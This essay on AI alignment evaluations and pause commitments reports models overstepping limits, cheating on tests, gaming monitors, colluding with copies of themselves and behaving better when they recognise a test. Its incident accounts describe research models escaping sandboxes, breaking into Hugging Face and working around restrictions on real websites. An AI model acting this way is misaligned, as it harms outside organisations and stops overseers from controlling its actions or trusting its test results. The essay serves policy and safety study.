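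There is evidence that Mythos 5's bad score reflected a real problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

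That is 21 percent, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. It doesn't confirm the 39 percent figure, because the tasks differed and ordinary users would have had a model with safeguards. But a developer that had dismissed the sandbox score as an artefact of the test would have been wrong about the kind of behaviour to expect.

The lower score for Mythos 5.2 is harder to interpret. The model may have become less inclined to leave the sandbox, better at recognising that Anthropic was testing it, or both. Anthropic had no fixed limit and rated the overall risk from misalignment as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, but complained that Anthropic ultimately relies on judgment to set its risk ratings after it has collected the data.

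### When models recognise the test

Evaluation awareness has become common. UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 usually considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) places this in a wider trend in which several of the properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

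A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, so the effect of the awareness matters more than its presence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge decided that awareness of a test had influenced a significant choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

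peralice tried to measure the effect in a small experiment on Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. The model had a task that it could complete by cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Without the sentence, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, and with it in only 7 percent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent.

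peralice called the work very tentative, and chose the sentence because it had been the most revealing change in an earlier experiment. Even so, the result matters for any fixed limit. At 10 percent, one extra sentence would have decided whether Fable 5.2 passed.

A study from OpenAI seems at first to contradict this. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring improved or worsened its performance, depending on whether the description was right.

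The two results are compatible if they depend on what the model believes the test is for. The sentence in peralice's experiment stated that the test measured the agent's behaviour, which is a strong hint not to cheat. A model that thinks it is in a test of programming skill might reasonably ignore a restriction that seems incidental to the test, and so get a worse score than it would in real work.

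Evaluation awareness can therefore distort scores in either direction, so evaluators cannot correct for it by assuming that every model behaves worse in real use. One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary work. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. It recognised traditional tests almost every time. For agents, OpenAI had another model simulate their tools. After OpenAI gave this model more information about the original work, a system did little better than guessing at telling real runs from simulated ones.

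Another remedy is to run the same scenarios with different hints about their purpose and report how much the rate changes. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has begun to directly track the difference between tests and real use. If a model's behaviour hardly changes when the hints do, its score deserves more weight, whether or not the model recognises the test. This approach is also limited, because testers can only vary the hints they know about.

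### Training to the test

A developer can also lower a score by training the model on cases like those in the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated how such training by Anthropic affects the model's other behaviour.

Their test used fictional dilemmas in which a model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 percent.

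Training worked much better when the assistant in the examples explained its values instead of just ignoring the temptation. The rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with almost three times as much of this material.

The original model would have failed a 5 percent limit, and the retrained one would have passed. But training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider this sort of training risky, since it can keep a problem from showing up in the test without solving it.

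In another set of training examples, the user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave advice. These conversations didn't look much like the test, but they also reduced the rate to about 1 percent, with one twenty-eighth as much training material. The resulting model did better than the others on an audit of misaligned behaviour.

Both models scored about 1 percent on the original test, so a trigger based on it could not distinguish them. The difference appeared only when the researchers looked outside that test. Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released, which had trained on scenarios like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios.

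Good scores can also come from broader training. The researchers also trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems acting well. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

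The content of that earlier material can affect how a model generalises even when the later training is identical. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models generalised differently. Knowing that a developer trained a model on good examples is therefore not enough to predict what it will do in situations the examples didn't cover.

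A trigger increases the temptation to train to the test, because a company with a lower score can avoid a burdensome response. Even honest engineers will try to fix a bad result, and the failed scenarios are the obvious place to start. Automation makes this easier. In August 2026, Anthropic described having Claude train models without human direction to improve their results on public alignment benchmarks. Some of those improvements may be real, but a public benchmark alone cannot show that once models have been trained to do well on it.

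The best remedy is to keep some tests out of training and use them to check whether an improvement carries over. Ideally, people outside the training team would write these tests and replace them once the developer had used them to make changes. The tests should also differ in substance from the ones that prompted the training. A hundred new blackmail stories would reveal less than a few tests of how the model handles a confidential file or a failed experiment.

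OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people look for failures. OpenAI acknowledges that each has gaps. The combination is more convincing than any one score but harder to turn into a simple numerical trigger, because the methods may disagree.

### What a bad or good score implies for later models

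A bad score shows that a model will misbehave under some conditions, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use, and Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason not to assume that tests always understate the problem. The score still gives the developer something specific to investigate. If testers can repeat the result and a neutral change of wording doesn't remove it, the developer should have to explain why the behaviour would not matter in practice.

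Past test results have sometimes given useful warnings of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's cybersecurity incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task, both of which Anthropic had already described in reports on earlier models. The incidents happened in tests with real internet access, so they are not evidence about everyday use, but the harmful actions had moved from simulated systems to real ones.

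A bad score is less useful for predicting the rate in a later model. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 shows how quickly a result can change, whatever the cause. But a bad score still shows that the company's training methods can produce the fault, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that the next version no longer has the fault, including evidence from tests that the company did not use to guide the repair.

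A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, even about the model tested. It supports an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves in conditions like those of the test, provided that the sample was large enough, the graders were accurate and the model did not behave well because it was being tested. For other conditions, the score is only suggestive. It can still contribute to a decision, especially if several unrelated tests agree and the model has few opportunities to do serious harm.

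Good scores also transfer poorly to later models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a forecast that repeated the old rates was about as accurate overall as the simulation, so many tendencies persist from one model to the next. OpenAI then found in pre-release testing that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A developer relying on the older model's results would have missed this.

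Greater capability doesn't reliably bring better behaviour either. Scale AI found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability and its propensity score. That comparison covers twelve models from several companies, so it cannot rule out the sudden changes that Anthropic warned in August could occur as a company scales up its own models.

A constant rate of misbehavior can become more dangerous. If one model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and its successor has the same rate but does ten times as many tasks, the successor will produce ten times as many failures. Each failure may also do more damage, because the successor can act for longer and has access to more systems. A limit on the rate that was acceptable for the first model could therefore be too lenient for the second.

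The same score can also be weaker evidence when it comes from a more capable model. If successive models score better and each behaves the same with and without hints about the test, the developer has some reason to think they are improving. In peralice's results, cheating fell from 53 percent for Fable 5.1 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2 with the hint, but only from 57 to 34 percent without it, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 4 percentage points to 27. Some of the improvement appeared even without the hint and may well be real, but someone who saw only the scores with the hint would overestimate it.

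## What did developers do when models misbehaved and no response had been agreed?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work because of how their models had behaved, although neither had promised to do so. OpenAI halted part of its research in July, reported a wider slowdown in August and paused its most advanced training again in September. Anthropic froze some training environments over the summer, and in October it cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

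### The July halt

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their usual safeguards to find out how much they could do. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they reached it anyway and looked for the answers to the test.

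OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. Copies of this model that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, then shared discoveries and divided the work. A few refused to take part. OpenAI identified four faults in the models' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another.

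In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected service and let the cybersecurity tests resume, but the people leading that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents were online again, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

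OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also deactivated and encrypted the research model. The company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece, allowing each piece to resume once it had decided that the work was safe under the new controls.

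OpenAI did not say who ordered the halt. Its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the investigation and received regular briefings. A review under the Preparedness Framework was to follow the investigation, so the framework had no visible role in the decision to stop.

### The August slowdown

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. On 7 August it had determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The slowdown was therefore a response to both the earlier misbehavior and Astra's possible capabilities, and OpenAI did not say how much each contributed.

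OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen the isolation of its research systems, attack them itself and extend its monitoring. The monitors had not been running on the tests that led to the break-in. The company later found that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. The monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored.

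OpenAI also wrote a small if-then commitment triggered by model behaviour. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rightly makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

The condition for starting the largest run was less definite. OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs first, but it did not specify how much evidence would be enough. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during a cybersecurity evaluation, but it set no public limit on the score for restarting the run. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and supporting software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about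 research, where OpenAI had been running models without those protections.

SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes a post in which Sam Altman recalled that OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The trigger is a feeling held by the people who would bear the burden of the response, and the promise doesn't specify what that response would be. When OpenAI did respond in August, its *Pacing our model development* stressed that the company had not paused all research, all training or anything its customers used.

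### The September pause

On 20 September another research model got onto the internet during a training run, this time through a configuration error. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that the model contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. That is about two hours longer than the 30-minute rule appears to allow.

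OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models, and stopped all other uses of them that involved tools. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Some news reports linked the two announcements, but OpenAI's incident report ties the pause to a model's escape from containment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

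OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again (AsiaOne, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Training restarted on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. By then, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack the new defences and fixed the flaws they found.

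The largest change was that models in training lost live access to the web. They now search a stored copy, according to Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026). Some outside connections remain for running and monitoring tests. The attacking agents found weaknesses in almost all the services OpenAI had kept connected after July, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws nobody knows about yet.

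OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the model had escaped and started a new one with more alignment training, although the abandoned run already penalised escapes of this kind. It published its main account of the new defences, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted.

### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

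Anthropic had its own incidents that summer, when Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In response, it paused some training environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where models run. Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, according to 北京商报. It had previously argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

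On 9 October Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic took this broad precaution even though it described the impact as minimal.

The suspension protects outsiders regardless of why a model misbehaves, but it may also weaken some evidence about alignment. A model that can reach only stored or simulated websites has fewer opportunities to misbehave and may more easily tell that it is being tested. A lower rate of misbehaviour after October would therefore not by itself show that Claude had become more trustworthy.

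### Did any framework require these steps?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt further development of a model that reached the Critical capability level for cyberattacks until it had specified adequate safeguards. This requirement could explain part of the August slowdown, although OpenAI said only that Astra might be at that level, and it let some of Astra's training continue under the new security rules. The framework had no threshold for misalignment, so the break-in at another company did not by itself oblige OpenAI to stop anything.

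OpenAI acknowledged the gap in August, writing that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a revision was under way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how the company detects, investigates and reports critical safety incidents, but OpenAI did not cite it as a reason for the July or August halts. The 30-minute rule, in force by September, called for pausing the activity that set off the alarm, which is much narrower than stopping all frontier training for 11 days.

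Anthropic's policy was no more specific. On misalignment it promised only Risk Reports, which is very different from promising to cut off internet access.

The law did not determine the response either. SB 53 requires only a report, and under the EU's Code of Practice the developer writes its own criteria for stopping. The companies therefore chose most of these steps themselves, after seeing what had happened.

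### Shlegeris's prediction

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, had argued in 2024 that evidence like this might not be enough to make a developer stop using a model. In his thought experiment, a developer relies on AI systems for most of its research and catches one planting code that would disable the developer's security. The safety researchers are alarmed. Their colleagues reply that nobody understands this single case, and that the model may have been imitating a story about evil AI from its training data. Stopping would be very expensive and competitors would carry on, so the developer keeps using the model.

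OpenAI's behaviour up to mid-July fits this prediction fairly well. Staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in May, but nothing was stopped. In early July the company treated the problem as an infrastructure fault, repaired it and carried on. The people who could have acted on the evidence did not know what it meant, so nobody needed to argue that it was weak. Shlegeris imagined a developer that understood the evidence and debated it, whereas here the evidence never reached the right people. An if-then commitment could have helped only if it had also specified who must receive such reports.

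The prediction was much less accurate after 19 July. OpenAI halted work at what it called great cost, described the break-in as a "warning shot" rather than dismissing it as a curiosity, and invited METR and Shlegeris's own organisation to investigate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported another case, in which an internal model related to Astra had used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator access during a separate test.

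It is hard to know how much of this change came from the evidence itself. By the time OpenAI understood what had happened, another company had been attacked and had said so publicly. OpenAI would have faced questions from Hugging Face, lawmakers and the press even if its own staff had found the models' behaviour unremarkable. The September pause is better evidence that models' behaviour can influence a decision, because the escape did little harm and OpenAI's own monitors caught it. But the company was under heavy public pressure then too, and its chief executive was already calling for the industry to slow down.

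The models' goals also differed from those in the thought experiment. They broke out to cheat on a test, and OpenAI found no plan to escape its control for good. A developer can explain cheating as a result of rewards that encouraged it, and can reasonably hope to train it away. The developer in Shlegeris's thought experiment faces a model that is working against it and also does most of its research, so it would lose far more than two weeks of training by stopping. The events of 2026 show that Shlegeris was too pessimistic about incidents like these, but they don't show how a developer would respond to the model he described.

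OpenAI had already stopped work over a less dramatic incident before it disclosed the break-in. In July it described a new model, built to work for long periods, that had learned what the system that approved its actions would miss. Each step looked acceptable, but the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The company paused the model's internal use, rebuilt its monitoring to judge whole sequences of actions, and turned the incidents into new tests. This counts against Shlegeris's view more clearly than the Hugging Face halt, because no outside victim had forced the company to act.

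### What would we have promised years ago?

Another way to judge these responses is to compare them with what a careful developer would have promised in advance. Under a proposal for *retroactive* if-then commitments, people would imagine the commitments they would have written in, say, 2020, check whether AI systems have since met the triggers, and then act as if the commitments had been real. One of the proposed triggers is a model that appears to be deceptive or misaligned. Because models have already behaved this way, the proposal calls for companies to pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and developers have put them in place. The pause would not require proof that a model is dangerous, only signs that it could be.

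Asking how a developer would have judged an event years earlier guards against treating it as minor only because a more serious one came first. In September, OpenAI accurately described a model's escape onto the internet as less serious than its earlier incidents. But a developer asked in 2020 about a model that left its training environment and contacted an outside service would probably have called the event alarming and promised a substantial response.

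By this standard, the July incident clearly met the trigger, and OpenAI's response fell short because the company paused but did not wait for outside researchers to agree on anything. The proposal has serious problems, though. Nobody can check what people would have promised, and someone who already knows what happened can invent a trigger to fit. Earlier expectations could also be wrong. Anthropic, for example, later relaxed the threshold it set in 2023 for models that could copy themselves. Anyone applying an imaginary promise from that period would need to allow for similar mistakes.

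The exit condition is the weakest part because safety researchers disagree about how dangerous present models are, so a pause that lasts until they agree might never end. A developer would have little reason to accept such terms for a promise it never made. It seems more reasonable to use the question of what a company would have promised beforehand as a check. If its response is much weaker than any such promise, it should have to explain what it has since learned that makes the response adequate.

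### How far did the evidence change what the companies did?

The evidence clearly changed some decisions, and a few of them were costly. OpenAI delayed training, discarded a run and held back its largest one. On 28 September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". This decision was about the model's conduct and, unlike the earlier halts, affected a product. The effects also lasted beyond the weeks after each incident. By the end of November, OpenAI was calling for shared limits on capability and Anthropic had delayed its next training run.

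The pauses were short, which is not a fault if the fixes needed little time. But OpenAI decided both what it needed to fix and when it had finished, and its record at this was poor. In early July it repaired one service, resumed testing and lost control of its agents again within days. After the much larger effort in August, another model reached the internet in September. Outsiders had looked at parts of the system, but Reuters reported in October that METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes to the weaknesses they found in its internal monitoring.

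The August work helped OpenAI detect misbehaviour sooner. In July the agents had been online for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to them, while in September the monitors took 15 minutes. But the shutdown then failed, which suggests that OpenAI had improved more at detecting misbehaviour than at stopping it.

When work resumed, most of the changes were to containment, meaning the barriers and monitors around a model. OpenAI also began training the models to stop when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their permissions on long tasks. It required evidence that this training had worked before resuming the largest run, but not before resuming other work. Eleven days would hardly have been long enough to retrain a model and then test it in enough unfamiliar situations to show that its tendencies had changed.

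Containment is a reasonable first response because engineers can close a gap in days and check the result, and the barrier works regardless of the model's goals. But containment becomes less reliable as models get better at finding gaps, which is how these incidents began. A developer that relies mainly on containment is again arguing that its models are safe because they *cannot* do harm.

On 18 November OpenAI published safeguards that turned part of this experience into a standing rule. Training takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research work, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. This is a much better commitment than the company had in July, because the response no longer depends on a meeting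 held after the event. But the trigger is an escape, so the rule would not apply to a model that cheated or lied without leaving its environment.

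## How would a commitment based on alignment evidence be drafted?

A commitment based on alignment evidence needs the same six parts as one based on capability: trigger, test, response, deadline, judge and exit condition. The illustrative clauses below fill in these parts for one threat, an AI agent that works on its developer's own code and tampers with that code or with the systems that monitor the agent. No company has adopted these clauses, and other numbers could be just as reasonable.

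The threat of a model seeking power for itself suits an if-then commitment. Karnofsky reserves such commitments for dangers that could do great damage and require safeguards that are hard to build, because a developer can adopt an easy one at once. One of his examples of a hard safeguard is assurance against this kind of power-seeking. In 2024 he wrote that it was not clear how or when anyone could reliably provide it.

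### Which models and which acts count

> The commitment covers every model that can run code or use tools on the company's systems, whatever its purpose and whether or not the company plans to release it.

Without a clause like this, a company can decide after a bad result that the commitment was about some other kind of model. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that one week after xAI published its limit on dishonesty, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent on MASK, above the limit of 50. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. But a coding agent usually has more opportunity to do damage than a chatbot, so this clause defines its scope by what a model can access. It also covers unreleased models, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

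> Restrictions begin if either condition holds:
>
> (a) a model gets around monitoring, tampers with code, data or research results, or uses access that nobody gave it, except in a test that researchers built to tempt it;
>
> (b) the company cannot show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model uses forbidden credentials in fewer than 5 percent of the scenarios in a reserved test.

Part (a) covers acts that are too rare for a test to find or too serious to judge by how often they occur, so one confirmed case triggers it. Part (b) is meant to catch a more common fault before it causes an incident.

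Part (a) leaves out the model's intent because otherwise every incident would start an argument about whether the model was scheming, imitating a story or clumsily chasing a reward, and nobody can yet settle that quickly. Reviewers can instead ask whether the company's security rules would have forbidden an engineer with the same access from doing the same thing. For a similar reason, part (a) omits SB 53's requirement that deception must materially increase catastrophic risk. Because (a) will catch some harmless accidents, such as an agent deleting a log while tidying up, the earliest response has to place little burden on the company.

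Like SB 53, part (a) excludes misbehaviour in tests designed to elicit it, but it covers an agent that deceives its testers during an ordinary programming test.

### A test that the company cannot tune

> People outside the training team write 2,000 scenarios, each based on a different situation, and keep them secret from everyone who trains models. Before the first run, they publish a cryptographic hash of the scenarios, the grading rules and the analysis. They run every scenario with and without a hint about the scenario's purpose, and use the worse of the two totals. Graders do not know which model they are grading. A run that crashes twice counts as a failure.

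A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation to check that the file hasn't changed, but nobody can learn anything about the contents from the code alone.

With 2,000 scenarios, a model satisfies (b) if it fails in 83 or fewer. If it fails in 117 or more, the company can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is above 5 percent. Any number from 84 to 116 is inconclusive.

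Keeping the scenarios secret prevents the company from training the model to pass. Fixing the analysis in advance stops it from trying different settings until it gets a result it likes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that it costs almost nothing to rerun an experiment on an AI agent with another prompt, another setting for how random its answers are, or another way of reading those answers. A company might keep changing the test in good faith, since each change would look like an improvement. In the experiments in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examined how the software around a model affects its safety, the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

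Researchers in other fields guard against this by preregistering their studies, which means publishing their predictions and methods before they see the data. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), reviewers can then tell a prediction from an explanation thought of afterwards. The practice can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress, but most researchers who have studied or used it recommend it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

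The same paper borrows two methods from clinical trials. The first is blinding, in which graders do not know which condition produced each answer. The second is counting every participant who entered the trial, including those who dropped out. The rule about crashes serves the same purpose as the second method, because a company could otherwise dismiss runs with unfavorable results as technical errors.

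The published plan should also limit what anyone may conclude from the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting evaluations, asks testers to state beforehand what they will measure, what claim the result will support, how they will choose or exclude tasks, and whether they will see a model's internal activity or only its outputs. Here, a pass would support only a narrow claim about forbidden credentials. It would provide little evidence about, for example, whether the model reports its research results honestly.

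Preregistration of this kind is practical, at least on a small scale. For *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a study of a single system, the researchers wrote down their decision rules, exclusions and consequences before they read any results. One run began 18 seconds after they stored the rules in a time-stamped repository, and its log recorded which version of the rules it used. They were less strict with the first set of rules, which they drafted during a run but before reading any of its output. After any surprising verdict, they also required someone to read the raw records before accepting an interpretation. A company should do this too, provided that the readers may correct grading mistakes but not add exclusions.

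### Who decides, and how quickly

> Anyone who sees a possible incident reports it to three reviewers within 24 hours. The company appoints one reviewer, an outside evaluator appoints another, and those two choose the third. All three see the full logs and decide by majority within five working days whether the incident counts. If they reach no decision, it counts.

The commitment includes a duty to report because OpenAI's early warning signs in May 2026 did not reach the people who needed them. Magic, a company that develops coding models, has a simpler reporting duty in its policy. According to the extracts that METR collected, engineers who see that a model has passed one of Magic's thresholds must immediately tell the company's leadership and board.

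Most companies leave the final decision to their executives. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or their delegate makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. At other companies, Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who made the final decision or who could veto it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* similarly criticizes Google DeepMind because it remains unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

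A panel with one company appointee lets the company take part in the decision without controlling it. The last sentence of the clause matters as much as the membership, because without it the company could avoid a restriction by sending the logs slowly or asking for another analysis.

### Responses in steps

| Evidence | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports a possible incident | Remove the access that the model misused | 1 hour |
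| The model fails in 84 to 116 scenarios | Have a person approve every change the model makes, until monitors catch at least 95 of 100 planted violations | 24 hours |
| The reviewers confirm an incident, or the model fails in 117 scenarios or more | Stop using the model on training code, monitoring and safety research | 24 hours |
| The reviewers confirm a second incident within 90 days, or find that the model concealed the first | Stop all use of the model with tools, and stop training more capable models by the same method | 24 hours |

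A planted violation is a forbidden act that staff insert into an agent's work to see whether the monitors notice it. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer recommends the same approach for safeguards against misuse. A dedicated team would try to defeat them, and the developer would treat them as sufficient only if the team failed.

The row for inconclusive results follows a pattern that Stelling and colleagues take from risk management in older industries. A company sets one threshold for a risk indicator and another for a control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and the company should pause if it cannot achieve this. In this row, the risk indicator is the number of failed scenarios, and the control indicator is the share of planted violations that the monitors catch.

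A single severe response would be simpler, but it would give the developer a reason not to find that the trigger had been met, which is the problem Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's old promise to pause. Anthropic's old policy did have steps for a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. Anthropic could first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were not enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

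### When there is no test result

A developer can most easily avoid a bad result by never running the test. Magic's policy has the best-known safeguard against this. Once a model scores more than 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, Magic must have a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities. If it has not developed adequate ones by then, it promises to "halt further model development until our dangerous capability evaluations are ready".

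The clause works because it uses a test that anyone can run today to set the date by which a harder test must exist. It also makes delay costly for the company, which would otherwise gain time by putting off the difficult work. Magic's promise concerns capabilities only, but a commitment about behaviour can use the same form:

> If the company has not completed the reserved test before it first gives a model access to its systems, or has not repeated the test in the past three months, it must act as if the model had failed in 117 scenarios.

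Three months is at the strict end of current practice. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, and sooner if performance increases sixfold, while Microsoft promises an initial assessment at least every six months.

Magic's wording is weak because the word "adequate" leaves Magic to judge its own tests. A company could satisfy the clause above with 2,000 scenarios that no model would fail. To prevent this, the reviewers could require the testers to try the scenarios on a model that the company has deliberately trained to take forbidden credentials, and reject the test if that model passes.

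### Getting the restriction lifted

> Restrictions end when the company has explained the failure to the reviewers and the model has passed both a newly written reserved test and a test of a different kind of misconduct. The company restores access in stages. It may try to meet these conditions at most once every 30 days.

If the model only had to pass the test it had failed, engineers would naturally train it on similar cases. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, warn that repeated rounds of safety training can overfit to the tests that found a problem, and may even teach a model to hide that problem. *Norms at a Price* (2026) concludes that researchers should read any improvement in compliance as "better passing" until they can rule out the influence of evaluation awareness.

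That assumption is too pessimistic as a general rule, because an improvement that also appears in unfamiliar tests, with and without hints, is some evidence of a real change. But it is a sensible starting point when a company has just trained a model to fix a known failure, which is why there is a second test. If the failure involved credentials, for example, the reviewers might test whether the model reports a failed experiment honestly. The 30-day limit stops the company from submitting many slightly different versions until one passes by luck.

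OpenAI followed a similar sequence after it paused internal use of a model for long tasks in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored only limited access, and only after new tests, monitoring and alignment work. The order is right, but the tests and the alignment work both drew on the same failures. The clause above would have required at least one of the tests to be written by people who had no part in the repair.

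### Restrict on bad evidence, or restrict until the company makes its case?

Trigger (b) requires the company to prove that one rate is low. Under a weaker *bad-evidence rule*, the company would restrict a model only if the reviewers confirm an incident or the test clearly shows a rate above 5 percent. Under a stricter *safety-case rule*, the model would stay restricted until the company has made a successful safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

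Suppose a company wants an agent to work on its training code. The table gives three possible test results and what would follow under each rule.

| Result of the test | Bad-evidence rule | Safety-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failure: 160 of 2,000 (8%) | Restricted | Restricted, unless the company can argue that its controls are sufficient anyway |
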